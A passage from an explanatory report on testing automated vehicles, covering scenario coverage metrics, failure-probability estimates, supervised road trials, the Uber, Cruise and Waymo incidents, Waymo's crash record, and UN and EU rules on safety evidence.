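Testers can also measure coverage by crash type. The 14 driving skills in the Michigan test are based on crash types that leave out more than a third of local crashes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the skills may not represent all city driving. Crash types are also very broad, since two cars can collide at an angle for many reasons.

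### How to reach 100%

Another approach starts from recorded driving. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, used highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They picked out ten categories of scenario, such as cut-ins and overtaking, and labelled the examples with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "decelerating". That gives 180 pairings of a category with a tag. Their score counts the examples of each pairing, up to a chosen number n:

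coverage = Σ min(n, number of examples) / (180 × n)

The recordings reached 100% coverage when at least 10 examples of each pairing were required (n = 10). They fell short at n = 100 because some pairings were rare, including one with only 12 examples.

The team also found that about 75% of the driving time fell into at least one of the ten categories. In the remaining time, no other vehicle was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise this share to 100%. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, a single category called "driving on a motorway" would also reach 100%, though it would describe almost nothing about the traffic.

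De Gelder and colleagues follow an earlier proposal that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. This makes the measure useful for finding gaps in a database, but it requires a fixed list of tags. None of the 18 tags covers pedestrians on the carriageway, so their absence from the database doesn't lower the score. De Gelder and colleagues also warn that a car must cope with the conditions it meets, which may differ from those in its operational design domain.

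Mühlenstädt and Bause compared recorded traffic with simulated traffic. They drew each scene as a network whose links show which road users are following, beside or facing each other, then searched it for 18 common patterns. In one, a car at a junction moves out of the lane and reveals another car ahead of it. This pattern appeared in 8.2% of 17,000 recorded scenes from Argoverse 2, but in only 0.3% of 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator.

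That 0.3% is about six scenes, enough to mark the pattern as covered on a checklist. The researchers had generated the simulated traffic more or less at random, so the gap shows a weakness in their traffic settings and not necessarily in CARLA. It is still a good reason to compare how often each pattern occurs instead of only checking whether it appears. The checklist was also incomplete, because its 18 patterns accounted for only 62% of the road users.

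### The probability of failure per scenario

To turn test results into a measure of risk, Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on scenario-based testing, define the *probability of failure per scenario* (pfs):

pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is the operational profile. The integral adds up the probability of every scenario in which the system fails. If testers group the concrete scenarios into logical ones, the formula takes the same form as the earlier sum for the crash probability:

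pfs = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

where Opᵢ is how often logical scenario i occurs and θᵢ is how often the system fails in it.

This notation connects driving tests with decades of research on ordinary software. Driving many miles is a form of *random testing*, which draws cases from the operational profile. Scenario-based testing resembles *partition testing*, which divides the possible inputs into groups and takes some cases from each. Zhao and colleagues list four questions that current scenario-based testing can't answer:

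- When should testers stop?
- How much risk remains when they do?
- Does testing by scenario always improve safety more than testing by mileage?
- How does the realism of a simulation affect the estimated risk?

They argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining, or *residual*, risk the assessors will accept. A coverage score isn't enough to make this decision because it leaves out Opᵢ.

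Suppose testers run each of 100 logical scenarios ten times without a failure and report 100% coverage. If the system's true failure rate in one of those scenarios is 10%, it still has a 35% chance of passing all ten runs. If that scenario makes up one in 10,000 of the scenarios the car encounters, the fault adds 0.001 percentage points to the pfs. If it makes up one in five, the fault adds 2 percentage points, which is 2,000 times as much risk for the same coverage score.

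The formula also assumes that the groups cover every scenario the car could meet. A real list leaves some out, so the formula needs another term equal to the probability of an unlisted scenario multiplied by the failure rate in such scenarios. Tests of listed scenarios provide no direct evidence about either number.

ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when no component has broken, addresses this extra term by requiring developers to make the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario sufficiently small. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but gives no numerical limits. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) cites the standard's warning that the risk from hazardous scenarios depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do, as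 well as on how many there are.

### More faults found, less safety gained

A long list of repaired faults can give a false impression of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing an average of one failure per 5,000 years of operation. Repairing 100 such bugs prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as repairing a single bug that causes a failure every five years.

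Rare faults can still matter in a large fleet. If 100,000 cars were in constant use, a bug that causes an average of one failure per 5,000 years of use would cause 20 failures a year, and some might be fatal. Developers should therefore rank faults by frequency and harm rather than just count them.

Zhao and colleagues adapt an older model to compare the two ways of testing. They assume that the system has one fault, which causes failures with probability q per random scenario, and that developers repair it completely if any test exposes it. After t random tests, the expected pfs is

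q(1 − q)ᵗ

With partition testing it is

q · Π(1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the number of tests in group i and dᵢ is the chance that one of them exposes the fault. If the chance is the same in every group, partition testing does better only when that chance is higher than q. If the fault lies in a single group, the result depends on how common the group is.

For example, take a budget of 1,000 tests and 100 logical scenarios, with ten tests for each. Now suppose the car has two faults:

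| | Rare scenario | Common scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Failure rate within the scenario | 10% | 0.5% |
| Contribution to the pfs | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Chance that random testing finds the fault | 1% | 63% |
| Chance that partition testing finds the fault | 65% | 5% |

Partition testing finds slightly more faults on average than random testing, 0.70 against 0.64, but it leaves two and a half times as much risk. The expected pfs after testing is 0.095% with partition testing and 0.038% with random testing.

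Other numbers would reverse the result, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. The example also puts partition testing at a disadvantage, because sensible testers would run more tests in common scenarios and choose difficult cases within each scenario. They would need an estimate of the operational profile to know which scenarios are common.

### Calculating risk from the parts

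Developers who know how a system works can estimate its remaining risk with fewer tests of the whole car. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. For each hazard, the team measured the uncertainties in the traffic and in the car's components, then combined them in a simulation.

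In one example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Assuming all miss rates were equally likely before the test gives estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to give the same estimate, roughly 100 times as many encounters.

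The reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. If heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 1,000, the car would fail about 90 times as often as calculated, but a test of 1,000 encounters would still have a 37% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues accept that developers can never be certain a perception system will work under every new combination of conditions.

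BMW also reduced the number of combinations to test by limiting the system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, although unexpected things can still happen there.

### Is the simulator good enough to estimate risk?

A risk estimate that relies on simulation includes the simulator's errors. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called *risk estimation fidelity*, which compares estimated failure rates instead of images or routes. A simulator passes if

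Pr(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

In the worked example, a "failure" is a near miss. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on real roads (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get only 83%. With 4,000 simulated scenarios, the confidence rises to 91%, which is still too low. They then improve the simulator. The improved version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and narrowly passes. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.

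That narrow interval is for the rate in the simulator. The real rate could be well outside it, because the test allowed the two to differ by two percentage points. Adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 500 real scenarios is also risky, because it may then match only those.

The failures can also differ even when the overall rates match. A simulator might produce too many near misses with cyclists and too few with lorries, and still match the real total.

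The measure works least well for rare hazards, which matter most here. If crashes happen once in a million scenarios, 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces a crash will appear to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the measure only as a first step. A failed check is good evidence that the simulator or the real sample is misleading, but a pass needs support from other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models.

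### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate the probability of outcomes missing from a sample. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The problem is to estimate, after n draws, the probability that the next ball will be a new colour.

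The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of colours seen exactly once, divided by n. To see why, pick any draw and pretend that it came last. It would have been a surprise only if no other draw had the same colour. The share of draws for which this is true is therefore a natural estimate of how often surprises occur. *Forking* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the exact relationship:

E[K₁(n + 1)] / (n + 1) = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

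K₁(n + 1) is the number of colours seen exactly once in n + 1 draws, and p is the probability of drawing a given colour. The right-hand side is the expected total probability of the colours still unseen after n draws.

For cars, each colour stands for a kind of hazard. Suppose one city has ten kinds of hazard that the developers don't know about, and each occurs on one trip in 10,000. Another city has 10,000 unknown kinds, and each occurs on one trip in 10 million. A car in either city meets an unknown hazard on about one trip in 1,000.

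After 100,000 trips, a fleet in either city has met about 100 of these hazards. In the first city, it has met each kind about ten times, so fixing them all removes almost all of the danger. In the second, it has met about 100 different kinds, nearly all of them once, and fixing those still leaves 99% of the danger. The Good–Turing estimate is close to zero in the first city and about one trip in 1,000 in the second.

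Engineers would say the second city's hazards have a heavy tail. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough unknown hazards to be confident that a car is safe may be too expensive for anyone, even if the car handles every known hazard.

Good–Turing estimation predicts how often new kinds of event will occur, but not how much harm they will do. It also assumes that observations are drawn at random from actual use, so it suits driving logs better than staged tests. In a simulation, hazards that the designers left out can never appear, so the method can estimate only how much of the simulation's own variety testers have yet to see. It still requires enormous mileage. The smallest estimate above zero is 1/n, where n is the number of miles logged, so a log of a million miles can't show that new kinds of hazard occur only once in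 100 million miles.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method, which covered conditions that never appeared in the data, to conditions that appeared too few times for a machine-learning system to handle reliably. This is useful because one recording of a snowstorm is hardly better than none. The paper applies the extended method to small sensing devices, not to driving.

### Completeness measures on driving data

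In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to highD. They trained a neural network to sort about 14,000 three-second recordings into categories. They then supposed that the recordings had missed one category, and calculated how many recordings would give a 95% chance of seeing every category, including that one. This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets someone must buy to collect a full set of cards.

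| Frequency of the missing category | With 64 known categories | With 128 | With 253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of these figures are close to 3/p, the same number as for a crash-free trial, because the same calculation applies to a category that never appears and a crash that never happens. The main exceptions are in the top row. Finer sorting creates known categories that are rarer than one in 1,000, and these also take a long time to appear.

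By this measure, the 14,000 recordings are enough in only one of the nine cases, the one with the fewest categories and in which the missing category is most common. Using fewer categories makes a dataset look complete sooner because it groups dissimilar situations together. Roßberg and colleagues say they have no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

The frequencies don't describe real motorways either. The team selected roughly equal numbers of recordings of drivers staying in lane, moving left and moving right, but real drivers stay in lane most of the time. The figures are also approximate, because the team ran far fewer simulations than their own formula required.

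Another approach tracks how quickly new problems turn up. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), by the German reliability consultancy JHP, describes applying an established reliability method to the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified. The project's methods included the Crow–AMSAA model, which fits a curve to the total number of problems found over time. If testers find 20 new hazards in the first 10,000 km and 20 more in the next 30,000 km, the current rate on the fitted curve is one new hazard every 2,000 km.

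Such curves help with planning, but Zhao and colleagues warn that models of this type can't be trusted in advance and are sometimes seriously wrong, especially for very reliable software. The discovery rate may also fall only because the testers keep looking in the same places.

### What the tests can and can't establish

A test programme can show that a fault exists. One repeatable failure is enough, provided that the test equipment didn't cause it.

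Such testing can also show where a safe region ends. For example, testers can have another car cut in at shorter and shorter distances until the car being tested no longer stops in time. The boundary they find is reliable only where danger rises steadily between the tested points.

Running the same cases on two versions of the software can show whether the new version handles them worse. Suppose 12 of 1,000 cases fail only with the new version and two fail only with the old one. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this bad for the new version less than 1% of the time. Whether the new version is more dangerous on the road depends on how often those 14 cases occur there.

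If testers have modelled a hazard well, they can estimate how often the system fails per encounter with it. With a sound operational profile, they can also estimate how often the hazard would cause failures on the road.

Such testing cannot show that there are no hazards outside the model. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee compare the problem to predicting the orbits of two planets without knowing about a third. Measuring the two more accurately improves the model, but it doesn't help if nobody considers that another planet might exist. They argue that developers can never completely rule out this kind of ignorance in open traffic, and recommend restricting where the system operates, estimating the remaining uncertainty before release and watching for surprises in the field afterwards.

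## How do scenario tests compare with supervised real-world trials?

Real traffic contains hazards that no tester thought to stage, so developers also test their cars on public roads with a trained driver ready to take over. But in these supervised trials, the driver prevents many of the failures that testers want to count.

### How a supervised trial works

A test operator sits in the driver's seat while the software drives. Companies write their own takeover rules, but operators generally step in when the car asks for help, when it is about to leave its operational design domain, or when they think it is about to do something dangerous, without waiting to see whether it does.

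The car saves its sensor data from before and after each takeover, or disengagement, and the operator or a colleague in the passenger seat notes the reason. Engineers then separate the takeovers that prevented a serious incident from those that were only precautionary.

Trials usually expand in stages, from a few streets in good weather to night driving, rain and faster roads. If the results are good enough, the company removes the operator, often with its own employees as the first passengers.

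Removing the safety driver ends the supervised trial and begins unsupervised deployment. A driverless car may still have *remote assistance*, in which staff elsewhere give it guidance, but they can't be relied on to brake in an emergency. A company can also return to supervised testing. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in November 2026 but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

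### What a takeover does to the evidence

Suppose a supervised fleet drives a million miles with 200 takeovers and no crashes. By the 3/p rule, that is enough to show that the software and the operator together crash no more often than Michigan's human drivers. Without the operator, the software might have crashed anywhere from 0 to 200 times.

Counting how often operators take over isn't enough to show how safe a system is. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report these takeovers, called disengagements, but the number can fall even if the system hasn't improved, because operators become more tolerant or the company chooses easier streets. One study reviewed by Zhao and colleagues analyzed Waymo's disengagements up to 2019, and its results depended on the choice of statistical model.

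Developers therefore use *counterfactual simulation* to estimate what would have happened without the takeover:

1. They reconstruct the scene from the sensor data, up to the moment the operator stepped in.
2. They let the driving software continue from there in simulation.
3. They model how the other road users would have behaved.
4. They record whether the car hits anything and, if so, how severe the collision would have been.

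Waymo used this method in a 2020 report on its driving around Phoenix, which covered 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without. Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation. Leaving out those 29 would have made the software look much safer than it was.

The third step is the weak point. When the operator brakes, the driver behind brakes too, so the recording doesn't show what that driver would have done if the operator hadn't braked. The simulation will undercount crashes if the simulated driver reacts better than the real one would have, and overcount them if the simulated driver reacts worse.

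Even a small error rate can distort the count of prevented crashes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 takeovers prevented a crash. A simulator that correctly identifies eight of those and wrongly predicts a crash in 1% of the other 990 will count about 18. It is right about 99% of the time, yet its total is nearly double the true figure. Nobody can check the individual predictions, because each takeover changed what happened next. A company can only compare the predicted crash rate with the rate it sees after removing the operators.

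### An operator who wasn't watching

A supervised trial also depends on the operator paying attention. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded the history of her movements, so the software didn't correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left it identified an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

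The operator was supposed to intervene in such failures. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier.

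Uber could easily have foreseen a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, but the NTSB found that its software wasn't designed to account for one. A track test at night with a dummy and a bicycle might have exposed the problem. Object-level injection, which sends the software a ready-made list of objects, would probably have hidden it, because the list would have given Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, one correct label and an unbroken track.

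Better software can make a supervised trial more dangerous. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert operator misses 1% of them, which gives one crash per 100,000 miles. An improved version makes one every 10,000 miles, but the operator is now bored and misses 20%. The fleet crashes every 50,000 miles, twice as often. Two-person crews, shorter shifts and cameras that monitor the operator help but add to the cost.

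### The Cruise dragging

Some failures appear only after the operator has gone. Companies rarely publish their test libraries, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a company had tested for a particular failure. They can still ask whether the failure was foreseeable and what a test would have needed to reveal it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after this kind of crash.

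The exact sequence was unusual, but a person trapped under a car after a collision is a foreseeable hazard. A test for it would have needed a dummy low on the ground, partly hidden from the sensors, and would have had to continue after the impact. Mixed-reality tests are poorly suited to this because a real car drives through a virtual pedestrian. The pass criterion would also have had to cover what the car did after the impact, because a test that recorded only whether the car hit the pedestrian would have missed the dragging.

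A supervised trial would probably not have found the fault either. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. RAND's hypothetical 100-car fleet would have one every five months to four and a half years. Even after such a collision, an attentive operator would probably have kept the car still.

### Waymo and the school buses

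American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses after stopping for them. Waymo explained how this happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, it could determine that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, a few days after the release had reached most of the fleet. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew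 of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

This hazard was foreseeable, and Waymo had presumably tested its cars with school buses. But a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the car. To catch the fault, the scenario had to run until the bus withdrew its stop arm, and fail the car if it moved before then. Waymo would also have had to repeat the test after a change to the prediction software that had no obvious connection with school buses. This is a good reason to rerun the whole scenario library on every release.

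The problem continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, also concluded that the recall had not completely fixed the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update.

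At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

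A test of the driving software alone couldn't have caught the assistant's mistake. Waymo would have needed to test the car and the assistant together, with the video quality and workload of a normal shift. It could, for example, add staged questions to the assistants' real work, just as airport screeners are shown fake weapons in X-rays.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Roadworks are even more common than school buses, and Waymo had trouble with them three times in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), also submitted by Waymo, covers the first two. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its procedures for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

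According to the recall report, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software to correct both faults and to slow a car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

After the fix, Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, another car tried to get around police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

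Waymo has since recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet, but does not yet have a final remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. For now, it has removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain. In the spring, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. Waymo responded in a similar way then, with tighter weather limits and updated maps as an interim remedy.

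Construction closures were foreseeable, and after April Waymo knew about this failure. A useful test would have varied the signs, the gaps between cones and the speed of traffic. It would also have included a second hazard nearby, since one of the faults appeared when the software gave another hazard priority. Sensor-level injection could test whether the car recognised the closure, while object-level injection would be enough to test how it prioritised hazards. The test would have to count entering a closed lane as a failure, even if the car hit nothing.

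The incidents also show why a fleet's miles are not independent evidence. Seven cars with the same software can easily make the same mistake at the same roadworks on one day, which is unlikely with seven human drivers.

Other combinations are harder to predict. On the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another over police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily hidden from view. A list of hazards would probably include an officer directing traffic, but might omit one who disappears from view halfway through. An automated search that varied the positions of other vehicles could have found that case without anyone thinking of it first.

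### What 271 million driverless miles show

These failures should be considered alongside the overall crash record. Waymo has analysed 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
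| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row represents about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 that human drivers would have had. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so the main question is whether the benchmark is fair.

Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

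It also raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the adjustment. The other two rows don't include this adjustment.

The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and older cars. Waymo might therefore have a smaller advantage over a sober, attentive driver in a new car. The figures combine many versions of the software, so they describe Waymo's record rather than the safety of the current version. Waymo says it judges each new release separately before deployment.

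Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, 88 of about 180, were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. These crashes fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's summary doesn't show how often its car was in front. If it usually was, unexpected braking could partly explain the smaller drop.

Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. To compensate, Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in their place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results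 are encouraging, but reconstructing crashes caused by humans can't show what new kinds of crash the software might cause.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found fewer crashes, but by a smaller margin. Over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than for human drivers, though the rate in Austin was higher than the human one, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

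Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the record is little evidence of how they would perform on country roads or in unfamiliar towns. The 82% figure excludes freeways, so it doesn't reflect the freeway failures. Driving past a school bus would affect the figure only if someone was hurt, so a fleet can have an excellent crash record and still do something dangerous that hasn't yet injured anyone.

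### Claim by claim

The table compares scenario tests with supervised trials and leaves out driverless operation.

| Claim or concern | Scenario tests | Supervised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures in known hazards | Strong, because testers can stage each hazard many times in many versions | Weak for rare hazards, which the car may never meet |
| Finding unknown hazards | Limited to variations on what the designers included | Better, but slow, and the operator may intervene before the problem is clear |
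| Estimating the overall failure rate | Possible only with a sound operational profile and a realistic test | Real traffic supplies the profile, but takeovers hide failures and simulation has to fill the gap |
| Repeatability | High in simulation, lower on a track | Low, because the same traffic never comes back |
| Risk to bystanders | None in simulation, and little on a closed track | Real, and dependent on the operator's attention |
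| Cost | High to set up, then low for each simulated test | High for every mile, with at least one paid operator per car |
| Change over time | Testers can rerun everything on each release, but the library goes out of date | The car meets new conditions as they arise, but each release weakens the earlier evidence |

On cost, covering RAND's 275 million miles at 25 mph would take 11 million hours of driving, with someone watching the road throughout.

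The case for scenario tests is strongest while a developer is still looking for faults. Software engineers call this *debug testing* and distinguish it from *acceptance testing*, which judges whether a finished product is reliable enough to use. Zhao and colleagues match scenario tests with debug testing and mileage with acceptance testing, though they note exceptions to both pairings.

Real driving has the advantage of not depending on anyone's assumptions about traffic, which matters even for familiar hazards. Waymo knew about school buses and roadworks, but its cars still failed in ways that its pre-release testing had evidently not prevented.

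### Using them in sequence

The two methods work best together. A developer can start with simulation, confirm the important results on a track or in mixed reality, and begin a supervised trial only once the car handles the known hazards. The public then faces fewer failures, and the operators can spend their time on situations the earlier tests didn't cover.

A supervised trial can also check the scenario tests. Suppose those tests predict one serious takeover every 5,000 miles. A trial of 50,000 miles should then produce about ten. If it produces 25, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and either the scenarios or their assumed frequencies are wrong. The trial can therefore show that a prediction is badly wrong before the company removes the operators, though it is too short to measure a crash rate.

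Each real event should then become a new scenario. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a student near a school in Santa Monica. The car braked, and the student reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. Replaying the recording would test only that encounter, so testers could turn it into a logical scenario by varying where the student appears and how fast the car is travelling. At 17 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 4 metres to stop once the brakes take hold, and at 12 mph it needs about 2. These tests could show whether the car braked in time and whether it should have been going more slowly.

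A repair can cover too little of the problem, as happened with the freeway closures. The cars drove past ramp signs in April and between cones in May, and entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Tests based only on the first incidents might have missed the later ones.

Waymo now has to show that its next repair works. To be 95% confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 closures, it would need to test them on about 3,000 varied closures without them entering any. Supervised cars would take a long time to come across that many, whereas a simulator could produce them quickly. But the simulated cones and signs would have to resemble what road crews put out, which the supervised cars can record while they drive.

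## What do regulators accept as evidence?

The United Nations and the European Union both accept simulation as evidence that a driverless car is safe, but neither lets a manufacturer rely on it alone. California instead issues permits in stages, and supervised driving on public roads is a step towards operating without a driver.

### The United Nations method

The UN forum that writes vehicle rules wants several kinds of evidence, or "pillars", so that each can make up for the weaknesses of the others. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* lists six elements:

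- a scenario catalogue, which supplies the situations to test
- virtual testing
- track testing
- real-world testing
- an audit of the manufacturer's safety work
- in-service monitoring once the cars are on the road

A manufacturer might run a cut-in scenario from the catalogue thousands of times in simulation and a few times on a track. Auditors would ask why it chose those versions of the scenario, and monitoring would show whether real cut-ins caused more problems than the tests predicted.

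The French transport ministry's DGITM (2022) argued that the scenario catalogue should not be limited to foreseeable scenarios in which the car can avoid a crash. This is sensible because leaving out unavoidable crashes can excuse the bad driving that led to them.

In June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules that share this approach. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and binds those that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada.

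The binding version is not yet in force. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the draft, numbered 185. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote.

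NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the template, and must give written notice if it can't. The United States so far has no federal safety rule for automated driving. China was already preparing a national regulation with more detailed requirements, according to the meeting record that accompanies UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

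Both versions require a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions and whether its test tools, including simulators, are credible. Neither version prescribes fixed test procedures.

This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves a lot to each authority's judgement. Countries that apply the UN Regulation also recognise each other's approvals, so one lenient authority could approve a weak safety case for all of them. Guidance on applying the rules consistently was still in draft in 2026 (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

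### What the EU requires

The EU's rules are much more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

| Element | EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | A minimum list, to which the approval authority can add |
| Simulation | Allowed, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage physically, if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible |
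| Track tests | Include lane changes, cut-ins, and pedestrians and cyclists crossing the road |
| Road tests | Include junctions, roadworks and officers directing traffic |
| Audit | A certificate for the manufacturer's safety management, valid for up to three years |
| Monitoring | Immediate notice of serious crashes, notice of certain other problems within a month, and a yearly report |

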